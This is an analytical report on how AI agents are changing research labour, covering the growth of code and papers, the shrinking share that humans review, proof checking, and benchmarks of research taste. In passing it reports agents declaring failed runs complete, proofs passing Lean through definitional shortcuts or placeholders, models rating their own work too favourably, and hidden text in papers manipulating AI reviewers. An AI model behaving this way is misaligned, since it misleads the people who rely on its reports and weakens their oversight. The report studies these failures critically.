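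Critics have focused on the disruption index. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that reference lists have grown longer over the decades, which lowers the index. Teams have grown over the same period, so large teams could look less disruptive just because their papers are newer. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adjusts for this and reports that disruption rises slightly with team size, by only 0.09 standard deviations between teams of two and 25. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that the original result survives controls for the length of the reference list, the number of citations and the period. They added that measuring disruption over a five-year window can reverse the result, because small teams' best work may take a decade or more to be recognised.

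The dispute resumed in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), which examined about 47 million papers. Large teams cite more references. The more references a paper has, the more likely later papers are to cite at least one of them alongside it, which lowers its disruption score even if it is just as original. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from the larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years or 30, so short citation windows can't explain the result.

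They also proposed a new measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the scores. It distinguishes prizewinning papers from ordinary ones better than the old index does, and it too shows that disruption rises with team size.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that almost every important paper counts as disruptive under the new measure. Suppose 1,000 later papers cite a new paper, and only 100 papers have ever cited a particular one of its references. Even if all 100 also cite the new paper, its score against that reference is (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.8. Most papers cite many little-cited references, which raises their average score. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 have positive scores on the new one. One paper Lin and colleagues discuss reported an exotic state of matter in sodium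 soon after another group had produced it in rubidium. It was a major advance, but it did not displace the earlier work.

Both objections are good. The strongest remaining evidence for small teams comes from a comparison of papers with equal numbers of references, in which teams' papers were more likely than single authors' to fall in the bottom 5% for disruption. That shows teams produce more work that strongly develops earlier findings, but it doesn't show that single authors produce more breakthroughs.

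We would learn little about cheap labour from either answer, because a paper with ten authors may come from ten professors or from one professor and nine students, and the index doesn't distinguish between the two.

### A hundred thousand volunteers

Astronomy has a clear case in which very cheap labour worked. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed about 900,000 galaxies that astronomers wanted to sort by shape. Kevin Schawinski, then a doctoral student at Oxford, had classified about 50,000 by eye, and software was not reliable enough to do the rest. In 2007 he, Chris Lintott and other astronomers put the pictures on a website called Galaxy Zoo and asked the public to classify them. About 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications.

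The astronomers had reduced the job to one small decision. After reading a short tutorial, a volunteer looked at a picture and pressed a button to say whether the galaxy was a smooth ellipse, a clockwise or anticlockwise spiral, or one of a few other types. Volunteers didn't need to know any astronomy or what the others were doing.

Each galaxy received about 40 votes, so nobody had to check the volunteers one by one either. If a volunteer is right 80% of the time on a question with two answers, the majority of nine independent volunteers is right about 98% of the time. The astronomers gave more weight to people who usually agreed with the others, kept a set of galaxies on which at least 80% of the vote agreed, and compared samples with professional classifications, which matched well. Checking by repeated votes took a lot of labour, but the volunteers did nearly all of it.

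Combining volunteers' votes can't remove a mistake that most of them share. Volunteers classifying spiral galaxies reported more anticlockwise spirals than clockwise ones, which would have been a startling discovery if the imbalance were real. When astronomers showed them mirror images, the volunteers still reported more anticlockwise spirals, so the excess came from human perception. Suspecting the result and designing the test required people who understood the question.

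Besides voting, the volunteers could point out unexpected objects. Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, noticed a strange object near one of the galaxies and asked what it was. Astronomers pointed other telescopes at it and found a huge cloud of glowing gas. A program that only returned one of six answers would have missed it, but the discovery still depended on professionals who recognised that her question was worth telescope time.

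Galaxy Zoo therefore fits both positions on cheap labour. Labour was scarce, and 100,000 beginners relieved the shortage. They could do so because a few experts had already chosen the question, divided the work and found a way to check it that didn't use up their own time.

### When every newcomer needs a mentor

Training programmes in AI safety research can't divide their work like that. In MATS, one of the best known, newcomers spend about three months on research under an established researcher. Many more people apply than the programme can take, and people in the field have often said that the supply of mentors limits how many it can train. The newcomers work on open problems, where a vote among 40 of them wouldn't settle whether a project is worthwhile, so someone with experience has to discuss each project with the person doing it.

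If 20 mentors each take three people, there are 60 places, whether 300 people apply or 3,000. Extra applicants only let the mentors be more selective. Unlike telescope time, mentors can come from the programme itself. If ten of the 60 become mentors a few years later, they add 30 places. A shortage of mentors today is therefore partly the result of how few people the field trained several years ago.

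When MATS staff interviewed people at AI safety organisations in 2024, small organisations mostly wanted recruits who were good at running experiments, and growing ones also wanted people who could manage other researchers. Agents have since become much better at experiments with a clear score, so the need for managers has probably grown relative to the need for experimenters. The later careers of MATS participants can't show how much the mentoring helps, because people who win one of so few places would often have done well without it. Comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed would be more informative.

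### Who trains the next senior researchers

The studies of laboratories measure only the papers junior researchers produce, not whether those researchers later become senior. By that standard, the 35% of MIT trainees who published nothing contributed very little, even though some may have gone on to run good laboratories.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models what happens to this training when machines take over entry-level tasks. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and much of what they know is tacit, meaning they can't write it down. A novice learns it by working beside one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert in the next period.

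Each project needs an expert and includes several routine tasks. Machines do some of these tasks and novices do the rest. Skill rises from one generation to the next because the best experts train several novices each and the worst train none.

Suppose there are 100 novices, and each expert needs ten of them. The ten best experts, with an average skill of 90, train all of them. The next ten experts, with an average skill of 70, have none. The table shows what happens if machines take over half of the novices' tasks.

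| Situation | Novices per expert | Who trains the novices | Average skill of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 | The 10 best experts | 90 |
| Each project needs half as many novices | 5 | The 20 best experts | 80 |
| The same, but each expert can run twice as many projects | 10 | The 10 best experts | 90 |
| The same, but each expert can run four times as many projects | 20 | The 5 best experts | More than 90 |

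In the second row, output rises at once, because the machines do their tasks better than novices did and ten more experts can now run projects. Every novice still has a job, but half of them learn from weaker experts, so the harm appears a generation later. In the last two rows, automation also saves the experts' supervision time. If it saves enough, the best experts train at least as many novices as before, and skill grows at least as fast.

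In the model, novices would be willing to pay to work with the best experts because they would earn more later, but they have no savings and can't borrow against knowledge that a lender can't inspect or repossess. The most they can offer is to work for free, and automation makes that work less valuable. An expert who replaces a novice with a machine therefore ignores part of what the novice would have gained, and the loss to later generations can outweigh the immediate rise in output.

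These predictions come from a model with strong assumptions. In the model, novices learn only from their own expert, never from a book or an AI system, and they never surpass her. Growth comes from spreading the best existing skills, so the model describes the supply of good researchers better than it describes discovery. The result would be weaker if the tasks machines take over taught novices little, a case Ide considers in an extension.

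Ide cites early studies in which young workers' employment has fallen relative to older workers' in occupations more exposed to AI. He thinks this fits AI displacing novices better than it fits AI saving a lot of supervision time. But the studies don't yet follow the young workers to their next jobs, so nobody knows whether they end up with worse mentors. Reports that more graduates are joining less prestigious firms are anecdotal.

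AI companies may be starting to replace novice researchers with AI models. In July 2026, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told a reporter that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. The Information's *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research Than Most Human Interns* (2026) adds that OpenAI is likely to offer few internships. Brown's remark is one researcher's preference about his employer's product, and because it covers only most tasks, it is a narrower claim than the headline's.

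Even if he is right, comparing tasks leaves out what the intern would have learned. Many interns go on to work elsewhere, so OpenAI would bear only part of that loss and may cut internships even if research as a whole would be better off keeping them. How much this matters depends on how long research needs human judgement. An intern who starts now might be ready to direct a group in ten years, and by then AI systems may be choosing the research questions.

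## Whether agents' output can be checked and used

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it has an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction the system may need, and the system's value depends on both. An intern's result helps a laboratory only after somebody has checked it, decided that it is worth keeping and combined it with other people's work. Agents have made results much cheaper to produce, so results may now pile up before anyone can check and use them.

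### What OpenAI's agents finish

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, they ran for less total time than people worked. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams set up for colleagues whose experiments wouldn't run, apparently because researchers now ask agents instead. One team has stopped the sessions and spends the time improving its systems, a small but direct sign that agents can save experienced staff time.

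Running time is a poor measure of useful work, because eight hours an agent spends stuck on the same bug still count as a day's work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that the output a typical research employee gets from agents has risen 124-fold since December, while code shipped per contributor has risen only several-fold since before 2025. The 124-fold rise is so large partly because the typical researcher hardly used agents in December. Even so, much of what agents generate evidently never becomes code the company uses.

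OpenAI's success rates are more informative. In the September figures, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI estimated that the rate at which agents succeed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures would understate the improvement if researchers moved on to harder tasks as the agents got better, and overstate it if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

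A low success rate can still save time if failures are easy to spot. Suppose a task would take a researcher T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and she needs c hours to find out whether it has. If it has failed, she does the task herself. On average, delegating the task costs her

c + (1 − p)T

hours, so it saves time only if c is less than pT. At a success rate of 46%, a three-hour task is worth delegating if she can check the result in less than about 83 minutes. The table applies the same rule to different kinds of work, with two of the success rates (for technical questions and training environments) from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

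| Kind of work | Agents' success rate | Longest check that saves time on a three-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% | 52 minutes |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% | 45 minutes |

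The rule assumes that a failed attempt is useless and that her check catches every failure. A nearly correct attempt may need only half an hour of repairs, which makes delegation more attractive. But if she misses an error, she may lose far more than the three hours she hoped to save.

A researcher would need a much higher success rate to use agents' output without checking it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from the companies' own data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks imply tasks more than 30 times as long, and Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. This is a good reason not to use the output unread, but agents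 can still be useful on tasks far longer than 16 minutes if somebody can check the results quickly.

### More code than people review

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, and the typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code don't measure quality. In late 2025, many of the staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own, but by mid-2026 they thought it was about as good. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The company had long put this job off. The engineer in charge thought it would have taken a person four years, which was more time than it was worth.

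Even if the code is just as good, eight times as much of it will contain about eight times as many bugs. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. The company looked back at past incidents on its chatbot site and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. Its engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer adds something to human review. But if people stayed as thorough as before and the reviewer caught a third of what they missed, more than five times as many serious bugs would still get through (two-thirds of eight is 5.3).

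People may review work less thoroughly as output grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed a company before and after a mandate to double output. The share of code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically after an AI review. The paper concludes that the company kept pace by bypassing human reviewers, who had not become faster.

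The share of changes that people review can fall even while the number they review rises. Suppose the number of changes did double. For every 100 changes before the mandate, people reviewed 89 and skipped 11. Afterwards, they would review 136 out of 200 and skip 64. They would be reviewing about 50% more changes than before, but almost six times as many would go through without a colleague reading them.

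He and colleagues found that AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, after allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change. Reviewers were therefore not simply approving AI-written changes without scrutiny. They accepted both kinds at the same rate, but that doesn't prove that the quality was equal, because a hurried reviewer accepts bad code as well as good. The study compared one company's review process before and after the mandate, but AI models also improved during that period, so the mandate may not explain the whole change. Engineers also chose which jobs to give to AI.

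Open-source software shows a similar pattern, mainly among the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines more than 2,000 code repositories from AI developers. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the changes by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people cause it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents existed, to below 30%. Even the earlier rate was lower than other people's.

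People new to a project don't seem to have their work reviewed more closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source changes made by a person together with AI closed without an explicit review. Changes from people with little stake in the project got through faster than those from core members, though the newcomers may have taken on simpler jobs.

Developers increasingly use AI to cope with the code they have to review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand proposed changes or guide their review, and 25% to decide which changes deserved their attention. However, 89% checked whether the AI's comments were valid, so automated review also gives developers more to read. Interviews with the developers suggest that the volume of code led them to adopt these tools, not the other way round.

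Code that passes review still has to reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Each release may now contain more improvements, so the gap doesn't prove that most of the extra code was wasted. But it does show that the increase shrinks between coding and release, whereas He and colleagues' study covers only review. Neither study measures research progress, and a software release is only a rough equivalent of it.

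### The Purdue swarms

Agents can get further on their own in theoretical research than on software for a large company, because they need little equipment and nobody else's approval. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, tried having agents do such research on their own at Purdue University. They had already built several generations of tools that kept a person closely involved in the agents' work, and concluded that their own involvement mostly made the agents stop and wait.

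They therefore gave the agents a description of a topic or a whole field, with no scientific ideas. The agents usually collected the relevant papers themselves, and could install any software they needed. The agents had instructions to make substantial, original and correct contributions, and to treat a publishable result as a milestone, not a reason to stop. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and the others had to correct any problem it found. The two researchers did decide when the agents should write papers and formal proofs, and chose among the topics that the agents suggested.

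Thousands of agents took part, all on one machine, and most ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. At the companies' metered prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

| Field | Potential papers | Complete drafts | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers | 22 | 14 | 937 |
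| Quantum algorithms for optimisation | 15 | 5 | 567 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 | 1 | 49 |
| Transport theory (how substances move and spread) | 2 | 1 | 54 |
| Aggregation kinetics (how particles clump and break up) | 2 | 1 | 59 |
| Catalysis | 8 proposals for laboratory programmes | None | 33 |

Most of the claimed advances are modest, such as a sharper version of a known bound, though a few drafts claim to settle published conjectures. Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked only part of the work and found no major scientific error in that part. They have not confirmed that the formal proofs prove what the drafts claim.

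The agents corrected some major errors before anyone looked at their work. In one project, they reported lower bounds for 269 of 289 test problems, each with a certificate, a file of evidence that a separate program can check. A later agent discovered that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. Only 188 of the bounds passed a second check, and a new run produced valid certificates for 203. None of the original bounds turned out to be false, but the automatic check had approved dozens of invalid certificates.

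At three working days each, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check the 45 potential papers and eight proposals for correctness, novelty and usefulness. That means reading nearly 11 pages of dense mathematics a day. Gusev and Bernal Neira think three days is probably too short, so the backlog may be longer. The agents produced all this in a few weeks and, by the researchers' estimate, spent most of that time waiting for their subscriptions' usage limits to reset.

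The experiment is good evidence that agents can write plausible theoretical research faster than two specialists can check it. It is much weaker evidence that agents can add to knowledge that fast, because nobody yet knows how many of the papers would pass review. The range of fields is also narrower than it looks, since optimisation, the researchers' own subject, accounts for 37 of the 45 potential papers, and the three physical sciences account for only three complete drafts.

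Gusev and Bernal Neira don't want researchers to become full-time checkers of agents' work. When a result took months to produce, researchers could hardly sign a paper they didn't understand. With agents, they can approve far more work than they have read, and an outsider can't tell which work they have read.

### When a backlog slows research

A pile of unread drafts slows research only if it contains something that other researchers need. If a reliable method could identify the best five of the 53 Purdue items, a specialist could check them in three weeks and ignore the rest. Without such a method, she has to read many poor results to find each good one. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a search through 700 mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős, in which an AI system flagged 212 candidate solutions. Graders assessed 200 of them and judged 63 correct and 13 meaningful, most of them rediscoveries.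 They examined about 15 candidates for each meaningful one.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, describe a similar gap between production and progress in science as a whole. The number of papers has grown enormously, while measures of progress have stayed flat or fallen. They argue that AI could widen the gap if it mainly helps people produce more papers, and compare this to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a tollbooth. The comparison fits the Purdue backlog well. But the gap, like falling research productivity, has several possible causes, so it doesn't show that checking is the bottleneck.

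Checking AI output doesn't seem to cancel most scientists' gains from using it. Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those who save time with AI, 46% said they spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The other 54% spend a quarter or less, so someone in that group who saves eight hours a week keeps at least six. These figures are scientists' own estimates, and Google, which helped run the survey, sells AI. A widely cited 2024 paper on AI and materials discovery can't serve as evidence because MIT has disavowed it.

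### Proofs, tests and repeated calculations

Mathematicians can leave much of the checking to a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies proofs written as computer code, so they don't have to trust the agent that wrote the proof. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to produce a claimed proof about fluid flow and another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean. Independent mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report later that month. Part of their job is to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one OpenAI claims to have proved.

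Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, but not whether those definitions capture what was intended. An agent might prove that every network of a certain type has some useful property, but define the type so narrowly that no such network exists. The proof would be valid, but the result would apply to nothing. In a formalisation of the kinetic theory of gases, human reviewers caught a theorem that held only because a class of functions contained nothing but the zero function.

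Such shortcuts are common. In one swarm that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 accepted proofs because the proofs used a placeholder that makes Lean accept the result without proof. Placeholders are easy to catch, since Lean can list every assumption that a proof uses. Somebody has to read the definitions to find shortcuts in them, but definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. Formal proofs can therefore save experts a lot of time in mathematics. In physics or chemistry, they can verify a derivation but can't show that its assumptions describe a real gas or catalyst.

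Automatic tests work for a wider range of results, including most software, but a faulty test can approve bad evidence, as happened with the Purdue certificates. Tests also don't check for faults that their designers didn't think of. In one experiment, automated verifiers with access to a program's logs found nearly all the execution failures that researchers had deliberately inserted. They found fewer of the mismatches between a paper's description and its code, which can occur even when the program runs without errors.

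Repeating a calculation is a stronger check than reading about it, but human reviewers rarely have time to do it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study whose team requested the materials behind 204 *Science* papers and could reproduce only 26% of them. Agents could make such checks routine. One agent has already tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 computational physics papers, and it raised substantial concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. A physicist would still have to examine those papers, more than 40 in all, to determine whether the concerns were actual errors. Truly replicating laboratory work also requires specimens and instrument time, which cheap labour can't provide.

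### Agents as reviewers

The remaining option is to let agents judge each other's work, since an agent's report on its own work is not enough. On a benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, the best agents finished only 20. The benchmark's developers examined runs in Claude Code and found that three-quarters of the failed runs had ended with a message that the work was complete. A senior researcher with ten such agents couldn't rely on them to tell her when they were stuck.

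A separate reviewer has no such stake in the work, but it may share the author's blind spots. In one study, a panel of nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that it was worth about two independent votes. The earlier formula for correlated errors puts the correlation at about 0.44. At that level, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent votes. Models have also rated their own output too favourably, and hidden text in a paper could manipulate them. Gusev and Bernal Neira reduced but did not remove these problems by having one company's model check work from another's.

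When experimenters planted errors or weaknesses in manuscripts, human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of them, so agents have a low standard to beat. Most studies of agents as reviewers tested models that companies have since replaced. It is therefore quite possible that agents already review some kinds of theoretical work as well as most people do, but nobody has shown this. Agents also need to fix the faults they find. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents whose papers experts rejected had identified many of the papers' faults in their own reviews, but mostly just added caveats.

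Experts could measure how good agent review is by checking a random sample of the results it accepts. If they check 59 results and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the accepted results are wrong. If 5% or more were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be at most 0.95^59, or just under 5%. To lower the limit to 1%, they would need to check 299 results and find no errors.

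Checking a sample works well for large numbers of small results. A company that merges 10,000 code changes a month could check 59 of them at an hour each. But at three days per paper, checking 59 papers would take 177 days, longer than reading the entire Purdue collection. A sample also gives only the average error rate, so a researcher still wouldn't know whether the particular theorem she wants to build on is correct. A new model may make different mistakes, so the experts would have to check a new sample.

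### Measuring the shortage of oversight

Companies could track whether checking is falling behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the oversight that research needs, the oversight an organisation can provide, and the oversight it actually carries out. The paper defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight carried out. The invented figures below, in hours per week, show why separating these quantities is useful.

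| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight needed | 100 | 400 |
| Oversight the staff could provide | 120 | 200 |
| Oversight carried out | 90 | 150 |
| Gap | 10 | 250 |

Before agents, this laboratory had enough capacity to check its output but didn't use all of it. With agents, its staff write less code and have more time to check, but the gap between the checking needed and the checking done grows because there is much more to read. Even if they used every available hour, they would be 200 hours short. Better tools or less output would then help more than stricter rules about review.

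Agents can raise or lower each of these quantities. They leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that would be unacceptable for people. They may also come to make fewer mistakes than people. But researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in it, and a company may use the time it saves to develop faster instead of checking more carefully.

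Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start by recording how researchers spend their time, which high-stakes decisions involve AI, and what AI systems have permission to do. Looking back at past work to see how well oversight had caught its errors, much as Anthropic did with its old bugs, would take more effort but would be worth it, because the simpler figures can mislead. For example, a company could report that people had reviewed every change when they had only clicked "approve". It could test its reviewers by planting known errors in the work and counting how many they catch, as experimenters have done with scientific manuscripts.

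## Whether AI systems can supply the judgement themselves

If senior judgement is the scarce input, the most important thing to know about AI agents is whether they can acquire it, because a company can copy a model but not a senior researcher. The ten assistants raised output only 1.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.5. Ten times as much labour and judgement together would raise it tenfold, as long as there were enough processors and time for the experiments. (Copies share their mistakes, so ten of them would add less judgement than ten different people.)

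People use "taste" for several different skills. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) includes the choice of problem, whereas OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, which describes a biology benchmark, uses the word for judgement calls within a single analysis, such as when to revise the plan. Four skills are worth separating because AI systems are much better at some than at others.

| Skill | A typical decision | How soon a researcher learns whether she was right |
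|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Which problem deserves the next two years | Years, if ever |
| Designing a study | Which comparison would answer the question | Weeks or months |
| Choosing the next step | What to try after a surprising result | Hours or days |
| Abandoning a failing line | Whether three bad results mean the idea is wrong | Often never, because nobody continues the abandoned work |

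### Questions and designs

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tests how well AI models choose questions and design studies in political science. The advisor is James Snyder, a leading political economist who supervised Hall. Hall and Myers asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the oldest of them GPT-3.5, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, which produced more than 260 usable proposals in total. Graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models, and others were PhD candidates who didn't know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach us more about something important.

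Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models often just compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, even though the two groups differ in many other ways. Models released since January 2026 look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determines whom a policy affects. Almost all of the leading ones beat Snyder on design, but graders still found the models' questions substantially less valuable than his.

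The result on design is impressive but overstates the models' ability. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for this kind of study have risen since, so a good doctoral student today might beat some of them too. The models had also read summaries of 22 of his papers as examples. Most importantly, Snyder had to find real data and carry out his designs, whereas the models could assume that the records existed and that the arbitrary rule really was arbitrary. Nobody has yet tested those assumptions by carrying out the winning designs.

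The result on questions is harder to interpret, because the human graders didn't agree consistently about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether a question's quality is a meaningful target in such a field, or whether people value a question partly because a person thought of it. But if the grades were pure noise, each side would win about half the comparisons, so Snyder's advantage must come from the AI graders or from a weak preference among people that shows up only on average. Either way, it doesn't measure how far behind the models are.

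Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, reduced this kind of disagreement before testing any models. They showed experienced researchers pairs of proposals for AI safety research, had them discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and kept only the judgements they held with strong confidence. These steps raised the rate at which other researchers agreed with the chosen answers from 53%, barely above chance, to 68%. On the final 92 pairs, they estimate that an experienced researcher would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. Random guessing would score that well about once in 25 attempts, and a lucky score is more likely when several models are tested, so Fable 5 may have little of this skill. The filtering also removed the pairs on which experts felt unsure, where good taste may matter most.

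Both tests measure agreement with people's opinions. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) instead tested whether models could predict which research other researchers would go on to use. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 about training language models by trial and error according to how quickly they gained citations over the next 15 months. Models were given descriptions of two papers' methods, without the results, and picked the more promising one. The rankings built from these choices matched the citation ranking poorly for all three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and longer descriptions hardly helped. The models did badly even though they may well have been trained on the papers.

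Mahajan and colleagues conclude only that these models don't have superhuman taste. They suspect that citations are a flawed measure, since a paper can gain them because its authors are famous or its code is easy to use. Nobody asked human researchers to make the same predictions, and they might have done no better. The three models are about a year old, and the improvement in political-science designs came after their release.

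### The next step

Researchers spend much of their day making small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested its models on such decisions, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its own researchers worked with Claude Code on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models read the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the researcher's choice or the model's was better. It rated the step proposed by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

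These percentages don't mean that the models choose better than researchers, because Anthropic knew that the researcher's choice had turned out badly in all 129 cases, so any sensible alternative had a good chance of being better. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a fifth of a researcher's decisions were like the weak ones and the rest were like the strong ones, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would improve on 29% of her decisions. It would improve on half of them only if more than two-thirds of her decisions were weak.

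Another problem is that the judge was given the outcome of the researcher's choice, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, so an idea that would also have failed could still win. A Claude judge may also rate reasoning like its own more highly. That bias can't be overwhelming, since the judge rarely rated the models' suggestions above the researcher's choice when the researcher had chosen well.

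The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. With 129 moments, a difference of 13 points is about twice its standard error, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The result would be much easier to interpret if a second group of researchers had also faced these moments. A score of 64% is poor if a colleague seeing them afresh would beat the original choice 80% of the time, but excellent if she would beat it only 55% of the time.

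A model can be useful even if its choices are no better than people's on average. If a researcher can recognise a better idea when she sees one, she can ask the model for a suggestion at every step and ignore the bad ones. But this makes the model an adviser, and she still has to be there for every decision.

### Does experimental taste double every three months?

By November 2026, some analyses had made a much stronger claim, that AI's ability to direct its own research had doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeded that of human experts. Hall and Myers cite these analyses to introduce their own test. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks fully self-improving AI is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, a reversal of his earlier view. He based the change partly on the same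 finding and partly on recent results in mathematics.

The source is TasteVal, a benchmark that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October at P-Zero Research. It tests something much narrower than directing research, since the models don't choose the problem, as NDTV notes. Each of the eight tasks comes with a fixed goal in AI development, such as selecting training data, and a score for how well a solution works. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent runs it on a single H100 processor and reports the results. The model keeps proposing experiments in this way until it has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed.

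Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The measure of taste is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needs to reach a score / processor time the model needs to reach it

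If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. The comparison is fairly strict on the model, because it sets the model's average over six runs per task against the best human attempt. So Opus 5.5 probably designs experiments at least as well as good researchers on short tasks with a clear score.

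The rate of improvement is more doubtful. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (interval 1.7 to 5.0). The faster trend covers less than a year, or about three doublings. When they compared the models' final scores, ignoring how much processor time each model had used, the scores doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no significant acceleration. If both trends continued for 14.6 months, the multiplier would rise about 29-fold while the final scores doubled.

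The two measures can diverge because each improvement usually takes more work than the last. Suppose an expert's score is 80 after ten hours, 90 after 20 and 100 after 40. A model that finishes with 80 has a multiplier of 0.25, since the expert needed ten of her 40 hours to match it. A model that finishes with 90 has a multiplier of 0.5. Raising the final score by an eighth therefore doubles measured taste. As models approach the expert's best result, small gains in score produce large gains in the multiplier, which could explain some of the acceleration since December.

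The multiplier is still a sensible measure if processor time is what limits a laboratory, because a researcher who needs half as many processor hours can finish twice as many projects. It is a poor measure of how much the ideas have improved. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either. About 72% of their submissions combined known methods, 20% followed a standard recipe and 8% changed a known method substantially. The tasks apparently reward skilful combination more than invention, so they can't show which group is more inventive.

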